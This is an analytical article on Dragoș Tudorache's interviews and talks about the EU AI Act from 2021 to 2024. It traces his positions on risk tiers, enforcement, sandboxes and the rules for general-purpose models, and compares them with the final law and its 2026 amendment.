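# Dragoș Tudorache's interviews and talks on regulating AI, 2021–2024

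## Who is Dragoș Tudorache, and which of his interviews and talks are on record?

Dragoș Tudorache is a Romanian lawyer and liberal politician who, with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets duties for uses of AI according to the harm they could do, and during the two men's leadership Parliament added rules for the most powerful AI models. Tudorache was a member of the Parliament from 2019 to 2024. From 2021 on, he explained the changing law to trade reporters in Brussels, think tanks in Washington, privacy lawyers and podcast hosts. The EU settles the final wording of its laws in closed meetings, so these interviews and talks provide a participant's public account of the negotiation as it happened. They are also a politician's account of his own work, and it helps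 to know which job he held each time he spoke.

### From a Romanian court to the AI Act

Tudorache became a judge in 1997, according to the biography in OECD's *Dragoș Tudorache*. He was 22 and served at a court in Galați, in eastern Romania. He told a group of teenagers that he left after three years because the post limited what he could do. Burcă reported the conversation in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*, published in May 2026. Between 2000 and 2005, he built and led legal departments in Kosovo for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and for the United Nations. He then worked on justice and anti-corruption at the European Commission's office in Bucharest while Romania prepared to join the EU, and later moved to the Commission itself. There he managed projects such as the Schengen Information System,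 a database that European police and border guards share, and during the migration crisis he ran the coordination and strategy unit of the department for home affairs.

Between 2015 and 2017 he served in the Romanian government of Dacian Cioloș as head of the prime minister's office, minister of communications and finally interior minister. He says an article he read while interior minister first drew him to AI. He had managed police databases and run an interior ministry before he negotiated limits on police use of facial recognition. He won his seat in the European Parliament in 2019 and became a vice-president of Renew Europe, its liberal group.

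The European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age, known as AIDA, began work in September 2020. Tudorache had pushed for the committee, and its members elected him chair by acclamation (European Parliament, *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*). AIDA held hearings and wrote a report, but it did not write the AI Act. In *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the introduction to a set of interviews in a New York University law journal, Lin (2024) however calls AIDA the organ that crafted the Act. Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official who worked for the committee, is more careful in the same issue. He says that AIDA did the groundwork and that Parliament's legislative work began only after it had appointed its two rapporteurs, the members who lead on a bill, in early 2022.

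Tudorache took the job for the civil liberties committee and Benifei for the internal market committee. Ide-Kostic describes the pairing as deliberate. A liberal took the committee that deals with fundamental rights, a subject more often associated with the left, and a social democrat the one that deals with markets and innovation.

In 2024, according to the European Internet Forum, Tudorache joined the cabinet, or private office, of Stéphane Séjourné, now an executive vice-president of the European Commission. The Commission lists him as diplomatic adviser for economic security and tech sovereignty, covering relations with the United States and China and sectors including cloud computing and AI. The Commission also includes the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the Act, so he now speaks about the law from inside an institution that enforces part of it.

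### What a rapporteur can and cannot decide

The clearest short guide to the procedure is one that Tudorache gave an American audience, in CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, the transcript of a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Its draft goes to two legislators: the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and Parliament, which voters elect directly. (Some writers on the Act, Ide-Kostic among them, say "European Council" when they mean the Council. The European Council is a different body, the summit of heads of state and government.)

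The Council and Parliament first work separately. In the Council, diplomats negotiate a common position, with a different member state chairing every six months. In Parliament, the rapporteur drafts amendments, negotiates with the political groups over theirs, and looks for a version that a majority will support. The responsible committees vote on that version, and then the whole Parliament does. The two sides then meet, with the Commission present, in closed negotiations called trilogues. Both hold a final vote on whatever they agree there.

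A rapporteur therefore has great influence over the draft but cannot settle anything alone. Tudorache said at CSIS that Parliament "can play with the text as we see fit", as long as a majority of the groups supports the result. He was more constrained than usual because he shared the lead with Benifei, other committees were responsible for parts of the text, and seven political groups tabled thousands of amendments. In the trilogues he spoke for all of Parliament, including members who had been outvoted.

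Parliament had no position on the Act until June 2023, so Tudorache's earlier statements about what the law ought to contain were his own views, draft amendments, or guesses about where the groups would end up. At CSIS he usually made clear which he was giving. He introduced one idea as "my proposal in my amendments", and said that he believed in letting companies check their own compliance, while others in Parliament wanted outside certifiers. From June 2023, when he said "we in Parliament", he was referring to a text that Parliament had voted for. He was stating his mandate when he told Euronews that October that Parliament wanted a hard ban on facial recognition in public places. In the same interview, published in *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks* (Fleming-Jones, 2023), he added that the centre-right European People's Party had thought Parliament's stance on law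 enforcement went too far. After December 2023 he was defending a compromise with 27 governments.

The interviews from 2021 fall outside all of this. Tudorache was then the chair of a study committee, commenting on someone else's bill.

### From proposal to law, 2021–2024

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council agreed its position in December 2022. In Parliament, the two lead committees voted on 11 May 2023 and the full Parliament on 14 June 2023. Trilogues ran through the second half of that year, with Carme Artigas of the Spanish government leading for the Council. They ended in a political agreement late on 8 December 2023, after three days of almost continuous talks. Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council did so later that year, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

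Tudorache often predicted these dates, so his forecasts can be checked against them. In Science|Business' *Europe too ‘defeatist’ on artificial intelligence* (2020) he said that AI legislation would go "much faster" than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which by the outlet's count had taken around nine years. He was right, as the AI Act took about four and a half years from the Commission's first policy paper in February 2020 to entry into force. At CSIS in September 2022 he expected both legislators to finish their positions by the end of that year, and hoped for a deal by the end of 2023. The Council kept to that schedule, but Parliament ran almost six months late. Ide-Kostic attributes the delay mainly to the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022, which forced Parliament to deal with the models behind such products. The deal still came in December 2023.

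His short-range forecasts were less accurate. On the eve of the fifth trilogue, in October 2023, he thought that one more round in mid-November could conclude the negotiations and that Parliament might vote in January. Both guesses were too early, the second by about two months. I read such dates as a negotiator's targets, because he had good reason to tell the other side that the end was near.

### What survives of the interviews and talks

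Two long conversations about the Act are on record in question-and-answer form, one of which is the CSIS talk. The think tank's transcript is undated, but Romanians of DC's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragoș Tudorache* (2022), a listing for the event, gives the date as 19 September 2022, which fits Tudorache's remark that the Czech Republic then held the Council presidency. The transcript contains errors that can reverse his meaning. In it, AI for industrial use "should be state regulation", where his argument requires "escape regulation", and enforcement by 27 national authorities would bring "a lot of the security" to the market, where he plainly meant insecurity.

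The other is a 2024 interview with Scott Patterson in the law journal that Lin edited. It is his most detailed account of how Parliament came to regulate the most capable models, but he gave it when he already knew the outcome. The record from the first half of 2023, when Parliament was writing those rules, is thinner. Visser (2023) interviewed him for the news service Table.Media in March. The other interview from those months, Agence Europe's *Despite “major battles” ahead, Dragoș Tudorache stresses need to complete future inter-institutional negotiations*, appeared just before the committee vote in May and is open only to subscribers.

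Other texts were edited before publication. Axios says it edited and condensed *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023). Axios and Fleming-Jones both add bracketed words to explain which models Tudorache meant, "foundational and generative AI" in one case and "such as ChatGPT and Bard" in the other. Those words are the editors', at the point where a reader would most want his own. Science|Business' *EU’s artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation* (2021) and TU Delft's university feature *EU sets the standard for “human-centred” AI* (2021) mix quotation and paraphrase, and only the quotations are reliable evidence of what he said. Heikkilä's *A conversation with Dragoș Tudorache, the politician behind the AI Act* (2024), in *MIT Technology Review*, is a write-up of an interview over sparkling wine at the end of a conference that Tudorache had hosted outside Brussels.

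An organiser's summary is even weaker evidence. IEAI's *Governance*, from an AI ethics institute in Munich, summarises an online talk from December 2022. According to the summary, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to prioritise AI rules in "the first hundred days of the year 2019", but her promise concerned her first hundred days in office. It is unclear from the summary whether the summariser or the speaker made the mistake. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, provides a paragraph listing the topics of a conversation in Tudorache's Brussels office around the same time.

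There are audio or video recordings of several later appearances. They include his keynote in IAPP's *Dragoș Tudorache on the passage of the EU AI Act* (2024) and a podcast with Benifei that Euronews released the week after Parliament's final vote. After leaving Parliament, he recorded *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, an episode of CSIS's The AI Policy Podcast. Two more podcasts are hard to date: one on foundation models and copyright, listed in Chartable's *Dragos Tudorache*, and one from the Irish research centre ADAPT.

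Two days after the CSIS talk, Tudorache met American companies in an off-the-record session, announced in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Roundtable on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act with MEP Dragos Tudorache* (2022).

| Date | Outlet or event | Format | Main subject | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2021 | Science Business | Article built on an interview | First reaction to the Commission's proposal | Full article, part paraphrase |
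| 2021, after April | TU Delft | Feature | The EU's approach beside those of the US and China | Full article, part paraphrase |
| 19 September 2022 | CSIS, Washington | Public conversation with Gregory Allen | How the Act works and what was still open | Transcript, with errors |
| 21 September 2022 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Washington | Off-the-record roundtable | Timeline and coordination with the US | Announcement only |
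| Late 2022 | IAPP, Brussels | Conversation | The Act and data protection | Short description |
| 8 December 2022 | IEAI, Munich | Online talk | Reasons for regulating AI, and governance | Organiser's summary |
| 10 March 2023 | Table.Media, by Visser | Interview | The definition of AI and slow talks in Parliament | Published interview |
| May 2023 | Agence Europe | Interview | The committee vote and the coming trilogues | Subscribers' text |
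| 26 September 2023 | Axios | Interview | His visit to Washington and US plans | Edited and condensed interview |
| 23 October 2023 | Euronews, by Fleming-Jones | Interview | Disputes left before the fifth trilogue | Question-and-answer text |
| 19 March 2024 | Euronews Tech Talks | Podcast, with Benifei | How the two men drafted the Act | Recording |
| 8 April 2024 | *MIT Technology Review*, by Heikkilä | Interview | The AI Act and his part in it | Written-up interview |
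| 5 June 2024 | IAPP | Closing keynote | The passage of the Act | Recording |
| Summer 2024 issue | NYU law journal, edited by Lin | Interview by Scott Patterson | The negotiations and enforcement | Question-and-answer text |
| 16 September 2024 | The AI Policy Podcast | Podcast | Next steps for the Act, the AI Office, energy | Recording and list of topics |

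## What did he want from AI regulation in 2021 and 2022?

In 2021 and 2022, Tudorache wanted the law to leave most AI alone and a single European body to enforce it. The adopted Act does leave most AI alone, but a single European body enforces only part of it.

Tudorache's earliest recorded reaction to the Commission's draft came in the Science|Business interview of May 2021, two weeks after the draft was published. He liked that it based its duties on risk instead of applying a blanket rule to all AI, but he worried about the cost of complying. A developer trying to work out what the law required might need a lawyer, he said, "which is a burden and a cost", and the burden on businesses was "the ultimate test" of the proposal. Sixteen months later, Gregory Allen asked him in an interview at CSIS what would show in ten years that the law had worked. Tudorache said it would be how comfortable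 people felt in a world largely powered by AI.

He also doubted the draft's ban on AI that harms people by manipulating their behaviour, opinions or decisions, because he could not see how anyone would apply it to an actual product. "Does social media fit the definition of manipulation or not?" he asked. The ban survived, and the European Commission's current overview of the Act lists harmful manipulation and deception first among nine prohibited practices. The Commission has also published guidelines with practical examples of what the bans cover. His objection was fair, since the legislators kept the concept and left the hard cases to guidance.

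### The pyramid of risk

At CSIS he described the law as a pyramid, with AI that Europeans "should simply not have" at the top. His examples were subliminal techniques that manipulate behaviour and, with some exceptions for the police, biometric technology such as live facial recognition in public spaces. Parliament was adding predictive policing to the list, and he expected an ideological fight over it. The Act now bans assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime.

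The next level down covers high-risk systems. An annex to the law lists the sectors where AI is likely to affect people's interests, and he mentioned hiring, education, critical infrastructure and credit. A company that builds AI for such a use has to document it, enter it in a European database and explain its underlying elements to the user. He insisted that this was "not bad AI", only AI that needed more explaining. The list is in an annex so that legislators can keep changing it as the technology changes. This was his answer to his own question in 2021 about how a law could cope with a technology that would advance so much within a few years.

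The third floor of the pyramid is small and covers systems that face only transparency duties. Tudorache's example was deepfakes. The European Commission's original draft, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), also set transparency rules for systems that interact with people, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The Commission's overview now lists emotion recognition and biometric categorisation higher up, among the high-risk uses, and the final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

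He put everything else, "let's say, 80 to 90 percent of all AI", at the bottom, where it escapes regulation. The magazine that interviewed him for TU Delft in 2021 gave spam filters and video games as examples. He cited no source for the figure, and it is not clear what he was counting. The Commission's overview says only that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A share of systems would also be a poor measure of the law's reach, since a single hiring tool can screen applicants for thousands of employers.

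The pyramid grew out of EU product-safety law, which has long regulated products such as machinery and medical devices sector by sector. Manufacturers must show that a product meets set requirements before selling it, technical standards spell out those requirements, and national authorities monitor the market. Tudorache said the Commission first considered treating AI the same way, but changed course as international bodies began to write general principles for AI, and the draft became "a bit of a hybrid". High-risk AI still goes through the product-safety procedure, with a check before sale and market surveillance afterwards.

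The AI Act broadens product law's idea of a hazard. Product law covers things that can injure someone, and the Act adds systems that can wrong someone, for example by refusing them a loan. Whether a system can do so depends on how it is used. The same image-recognition software is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but of no concern to the regulator when it sorts holiday photos.

### Who carries the duties

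Tudorache also wanted use to determine whom the law should bind. At CSIS, he said that a company comes under the law when it gives AI a risky purpose. Someone who only writes the underlying code, with no data and no particular use, is "regulation free". If another company trains that code and directs it to a use on the list, that company makes what his amendments called a "significant change" and must comply with the Act. Tudorache called this duty liability, though he didn't mean paying damages.

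Allen tested the rule on an example with three companies. The first makes generic computer-vision software, which identifies what is in a video. The second adapts the software to spot rust on industrial parts. The third, perhaps a factory or a power plant, buys the adapted software and uses it to decide which parts are too corroded to keep. Allen supposed that the second company would carry the duties. Tudorache agreed in principle but said that none of the three would carry them in this case, because software that looks at rusted parts uses no personal data and does not affect the interests of individuals. He was "fighting to introduce such a filter in the text" for what he called industrial AI.

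Allen then suggested a different reason, that industrial production already has its own safety rules. Tudorache answered "Absolutely," as if it were the same point, but the two reasons lead to different conclusions. No regulator needs to look at software that affects nobody, whereas if other safety law covers the software, somebody still has to make sure that law deals with the ways AI fails. The first reason also does not hold in Allen's own example. A power plant that keeps a corroded part in service because the software missed the rust can injure people, whether or not the software ever handled personal data.

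The Act contains no general exemption for industrial AI. It treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure or in certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that software is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety. A rust detector that helps a factory arrange its production flow is therefore outside the high-risk category, as Tudorache wanted, but one that clears parts for further use in a power plant may well be in it. The amendment also took machinery out of the Act's main regime and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028.

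The general rule about purpose did become law. Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, an annotated copy of the provision by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets out three ways in which a company takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a "substantial modification", the final text's version of his significant change.
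- It gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so.

The original maker then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to cooperate with the new provider. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original maker can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The duty fixes a weakness in the rule as he first put it, since the company that adapts a system often cannot explain the parts it did not build.

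He had given the same assurance in Parliament that spring. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* covers a committee debate of 11 May 2022, in which he rejected arguments from the Council for excluding certain types of AI from the law. He added that companies that made general-purpose systems "need not worry" because they would bear no regulatory burden. The two statements are consistent if duties apply only at the point of use. They are harder to reconcile with his and Benifei's draft report, which added systems capable of writing informative or scientific articles to the high-risk list, and they no longer held in 2023, when Parliament put duties on foundation models regardless of their use.

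### What counts as AI, and who checks

In that May debate, Tudorache defended the broadest possible definition of AI. He said a narrow one "would leave gaps" and let companies use AI without oversight. Two members of the European People's Party objected. Axel Voss wanted to concentrate on autonomous systems, and Deirdre Clune said people in industry and universities found some of the definitions complicated.

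By September he was presenting both sides without openly taking either. Supporters of a broad definition argued that it did no harm, because the lists of banned and high-risk uses would narrow the law's reach anyway. Opponents replied that companies need to know whether the law covers them at all, and that the Commission's wording came close to defining software in general. The pyramid supports the first argument, since if most AI carries no duties, being classed as AI places little burden on a company. Tudorache still told Allen that precise definitions and exceptions would help companies innovate. His solution was to stay close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, because partner countries already accepted it.

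He got that. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, and the wording is close to the OECD's. Inference is meant to separate AI from ordinary software. The Commission has had to issue guidelines on this definition too.

Parliament was more plainly divided over certification. Tudorache argued for self-assessment because hiring an outside certifier "means an additional burden". His opponents answered that an outside check gives additional guarantees that companies comply. Their argument is serious because a company that assesses its own hiring software has an obvious interest in passing it. Allen contrasted aircraft makers, which can live with outside assessment, with a start-up of three employees, which the same regime might not suit. The comparison helped Tudorache's side, but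 only to a degree, since a company's size has little to do with how much harm its product can do.

Tudorache largely got what he wanted on this point. Under *Article 43*, which the European Commission publishes online, companies assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas of high-risk use. In the eighth, biometrics, a company may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where these are available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must bring in an outside body. AI inside regulated products follows the procedure set by the law covering that product. Tudorache's opponents could still get their way, because the Commission can extend outside checks to the other seven areas after considering how well self-assessment protects people.

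The Act places even more trust in companies by letting a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk, although it falls in a listed area, because it poses no significant risk. The provider must document that judgement and register the system in the EU database before selling it, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

### Sandboxes

Tudorache proposed regulatory sandboxes for companies unsure of their position, so that they could test a product with the regulator before selling it. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, follows researchers who trace the idea to British rules for financial technology in 2016. Tudorache had backed sandboxes in his first interview, and at CSIS he complained that the Commission's draft treated them as "a bit of an afterthought".

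Tudorache wanted regulatory sandboxes to do more than host tests. A company should leave the sandbox compliant, and the regulator should pass on what it had learned to the people who revise the rules. Allen pointed out that American sandboxes usually relax a strict rule, as when Arizona let self-driving cars onto its roads under agreed safeguards. Tudorache's version was mainly meant to help companies find out which rules apply to them. A company in a listed sector might learn that its product falls below the risk threshold and "scale down" its compliance. Another company, whose software helps banks judge their clients' credit risk, might suspect "a bit of a risk" and learn that it faces the full set of duties.

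Tudorache thought even a big company with "a whole army of lawyers" would feel safer after talking to the regulator, but he also had in mind the young engineer with an idea and no compliance department. So he wanted regulatory sandboxes almost everywhere, down to regional and municipal level, and some that crossed borders.

The law gave him most of this on paper. Each member state must set up at least one sandbox. The Act also provides for regional, local and joint ones, according to *Article 57*, a copy of the provision published by the technology consultancy INNOQ. The sandboxes were originally due by August 2026, but the European Union moved the deadline to August 2027 in the same July amendment that let the AI Office open its own. Marcelin reports that researchers see problems of design, fragmentation and timing. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) questions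 whether regulators have the capacity to run them, whether countries will coordinate, and whether companies will want to join. Tudorache made the first two complaints about national enforcement in general.

### The case against 27 enforcers

The Commission's draft left enforcement to the member states, which Tudorache disliked from the start. He cited the GDPR, which he told Science|Business was supposed to apply uniformly but had "got fragmented into 27 mini-GDPRs" because it left too much interpretation to governments. At CSIS he said that authorities in different countries gave the same company different accounts of what it was doing right and wrong. He had told TU Delft in 2021 that European companies could compete with American and Chinese ones only if they had the whole internal market to grow in.

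Public bodies also struggle to hire and keep people who understand AI. Tudorache did not believe that 27 governments recruiting separately would succeed, but he thought a single European body might at least compete with private employers.

His amendments proposed a European AI Centre as that body. It would apply the law uniformly, and every member state would be on its board. Developers and representatives of users would also take part in its discussions, including those about changes to the high-risk annex, because he thought only people who work with the technology could keep the list up to date with it. He told Allen in the same conversation that many interests were trying to get themselves excluded from that list. He did not explain how the centre would prevent this once they were taking part in its discussions.

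Tudorache did not want a new board for every digital law. In 2021 he expected perhaps six of them, "a bit of a cacophony", and by 2022 he was arguing for a common structure across the EU's rules on platforms, digital markets and AI. He does not seem to have wanted national regulators to disappear. According to the organiser's summary of his December 2022 talk at IEAI, he accepted that they would still be needed, in connection with the sandboxes.

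The adopted Act divides oversight between national and European bodies. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires each member state to name at least one authority to oversee the certifiers and one to monitor the market. Each state must also give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, which he thought governments could not do. At European level, Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, a law firm's guide to this part of the Act, lists the AI Office, a board, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. Stakeholders sit on the forum, which can advise but has no share in the decisions.

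Part of his warning has proved correct. Governments had until August 2025 to publish contact details for their authorities. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine member states where the status of these authorities was clear, twelve where it was partly clear and six where it was unclear. Austria had a service desk for companies but had appointed neither kind of authority. When the EU amended the Act that July, it wrote in the new law that delays in setting up national authorities and technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

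This is evidence for what he said about capacity. His main prediction, that 27 authorities would interpret the same rules in 27 ways, has hardly been tested, because most of those rules do not apply yet.

The amendment also moved some power from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also has sole charge of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, where it has to coordinate with the officials who enforce the platform rules. It can inspect premises and impose fines. This is closer to the central body Tudorache proposed, but it mostly helps companies large enough to have their own model. Such a company answers to the AI Office if it sells a hiring tool built on its model, while a start-up that builds the same tool on somebody else's model still answers to the national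 authorities. In May 2021, Tudorache had been worried about the legal bills of small developers like that start-up.

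## How did his position on the most powerful AI models change from 2023?

In 2022, Tudorache wanted the law to apply to a company only when it gave AI a risky purpose. From the spring of 2023, he also wanted the makers of the most powerful models to have duties regardless of how those models were later used. He kept the pyramid that ranks uses by risk and added a second test based on the model itself.

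He attributed the change to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," he told the Associated Press in May 2023, in a story The Christian Science Monitor ran as *Europe’s first AI rules*. He said any remaining doubt about whether the law needed to address such systems had quickly vanished. According to the story, the Commission's draft barely mentioned general-purpose AI, and the members working on the Act had been unsure whether or how to include it. Tudorache had been closer to the doubters than his remark suggests, having told makers of general-purpose systems a year earlier that they "need not worry".

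### The open letter of April 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model. Elon Musk and more than a thousand other technology figures signed it. Twelve members of the European Parliament replied on 17 April with an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. The two rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, headed the list of signatories, who came from five of Parliament's seven political groups. The list also included Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, who had argued with Tudorache the year before about the definition of AI.

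The signatories described the AI Act as a tool "meant to cover specific high-risk use-cases". They were now convinced that it also needed "a complementary set of preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose systems, and they promised to write rules for foundation models into the Act. This was a concession, because a law that assigns duties by use imposes none on a model until someone uses it for a listed purpose.

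In the rest of the letter, the signatories asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and US president Joe Biden to convene a global summit to agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They asked democratic countries to think about how to oversee such AI, and other countries to show restraint. They asked laboratories to make their models safer, to be more open with regulators, and to "maintain control over the evolution" of what they were building. A global summit took place that November, but the British government convened it.

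The signatories disagreed with some of the institute's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. Speaking for himself, Tudorache was blunter. He called the proposed pause "unnecessarily alarmist", Fox News reported, but also "another signal" that politicians needed to take the issue seriously. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was delighted with the signatories' reply. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that lawmakers could think whatever they wanted "as long as they do the right thing", and said that a key goal of the institute's letter had been to bring regulation into the mainstream. Parliament's rules, unlike the proposed pause, would let the training of stronger models continue under conditions.

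### From foundation models to "apex models"

In early May, Tudorache predicted that the governments would also have to reopen the question. He said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that the previous autumn they had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT, but "the reality has changed".

Parliament's text of June 2023 put duties on every provider of a foundation model. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that these duties were added on top of the risk categories, and inferred that the legislators expected the categories to miss some harms. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter explain Parliament's reasoning in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), drawing on an account by Voss's adviser Kai Zenner. Parliament wanted developers to look for risks, test their models and document them early, so that problems such as language bias could be found before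 other companies built products on the models.

By October, Tudorache was describing the scheme more narrowly. In his interview with Fleming-Jones, he said that Parliament had introduced "stringent obligations on apex models of AI", although the June text applied to foundation models of any size. Later in the interview, he conceded that the term had grown to include smaller models and that the rules needed "better targeting". He expected the negotiators to narrow the definition and did not want to weaken the duties. He was certain that ChatGPT would stay covered because it was "at the top of the food chain", but said the negotiators still needed "technical criteria" for deciding which other models belonged there.

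In the same interview he gave two accounts of what the governments had wanted. He first said that the Council's opening position "did not deal with this", and a few answers later that it had focused on "the value chain and general purpose AI". The second account is accurate. The Council's text of December 2022 had a separate title on general-purpose AI systems, which it defined by functions such as image recognition, translation and answering questions. If such a system could serve a high-risk use, its maker would have had to meet high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had specified how in a further act. The maker could also have avoided these duties by ruling out, in good faith, all high-risk uses in its instructions.

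The governments had a rule for general-purpose AI, but it was weak and still depended on whether the AI was put to risky uses. Parliament added duties that applied regardless of use. Tudorache's excuse for the governments, that ChatGPT "had not really surfaced" when they decided, is fair, since they adopted their position only six days after its release.

Tudorache saw no scenario in which the rules for foundation models would be dropped from the law. Within weeks, France, Germany and Italy were pressing for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Gstrein and colleagues describe the subject as one of the most controversial in the negotiations. The December deal kept the rules, though in a different form.

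### Two tiers and a threshold

The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models". It defines them by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and divides them into two tiers.

The lower tier covers all of these models. A provider must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are largely exempt from the first two duties unless they belong to the upper tier. The copyright rules came from Parliament. According to *EU’s AI Office holds promise for right holders to enforce copyright rules* (Newman, Swift and Krupa, 2024), the Commission had left them out because it thought existing law was enough.

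The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. Providers must report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

The technical criterion that Tudorache had been looking for turned out to be the amount of computation that goes into training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

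6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the line. Twice as many parameters would put it well over. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take about a month to reach the threshold.

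The computation threshold is practical because a laboratory can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, without any agreed test of what the model can do. However, computation does not measure ability directly, and better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in the upper tier or change the threshold itself.

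Tudorache's own account of how the negotiators reached the compromise exists only as a podcast recording. Chartable's listing includes the "back story" and the choice of thresholds among the topics, but does not give his answers.

At a festival in Cannes in February 2024, someone asked Tudorache whether the EU would write a law like the AI Act for quantum computing. He thought it would not, because he saw quantum computing mainly as a foundation for faster and smarter AI. According to IoT World Today's *Lawmaker Behind EU AI Act Says Quantum Equivalent Unlikely*, he said that foundation models had emerged because computing power had "moved along", and that the Act would have to be "kept in sync" with computing power. He had used almost the same words about the annex of high-risk uses at CSIS in 2022.

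He didn't say which way the threshold should move. If the upper tier is only for the most powerful models, growing computing power is a reason to raise the threshold, because more ordinary models will cross 10^25. More efficient training, however, is a reason to lower it.

### The same product under both rules

The change is visible in a hypothetical case where a laboratory releases a language model and a bank uses it to build a system that scores loan applicants. Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses.

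| Who | Tudorache's rule of 2022 | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, model below the threshold | No duties | Documentation, information for the bank, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Laboratory, model above the threshold | No duties | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security |
| Bank | All the high-risk duties | All the high-risk duties, from December 2027 |

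The bank's position is nearly the same in both columns. It gave the model its risky purpose, so it must make sure that the scorer meets the requirements. Suppose the model misreads applications written in a regional dialect. Under the 2022 rule, each bank using the model would have had to discover this by itself, without having built the model. Under the Act, the laboratory has to tell the bank about the model's capabilities and limits. The laboratory answers to the AI Office for this, while the bank answers to a national authority. The laboratory would have its duties even if no bank ever used the model.

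Tudorache's 2022 remarks also leave a gap in this case. The company he called "regulation free" had only written untrained code, whereas a laboratory that releases a language model has already trained it and put it on the market, though without giving it a particular purpose. His emphasis on purpose and his assurance to makers of general-purpose systems both suggest that the laboratory would have no duties. But his description of the exempt company does not fit the maker of the language model that dominated the debate a few months later.

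### How much of this was about existential risk?

Tudorache has given two accounts of how he came to AI. At CSIS in 2022, he credited the article he had read as interior minister, which was about how AI would change societies, economies and especially governments, which would have to become "some sort of platform states" to deliver the services people expected. He did not mention any danger to humanity.

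In 2024 Tudorache told *MIT Technology Review* that his interest in AI went back to 2015 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control and might destroy them. The book made Tudorache see AI's potential and its dangers, according to Romania Insider's summary of the interview, *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU’s regulation of AI*.

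Both accounts could be true, since he could have read both the article and the book. But they give different reasons for his interest, and the dates do not quite match, because the interior ministry was the last of the three government posts he held between 2015 and 2017. He gave the first account to a policy audience before ChatGPT and the second after a year of public argument about superintelligence. The book is therefore weak evidence of what he had in mind when he negotiated the law.

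In his other statements from these years, he did not directly claim that AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The open letter comes closest. In it, he and eleven other signatories asked laboratories to "maintain control" and warned that, without action, AI could develop faster than people's ability to steer it. When the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio voiced their fears in May 2023, he told the Associated Press that such warnings showed the EU had made "the right call" by starting on AI rules in 2021. He did not say whether he shared those fears.

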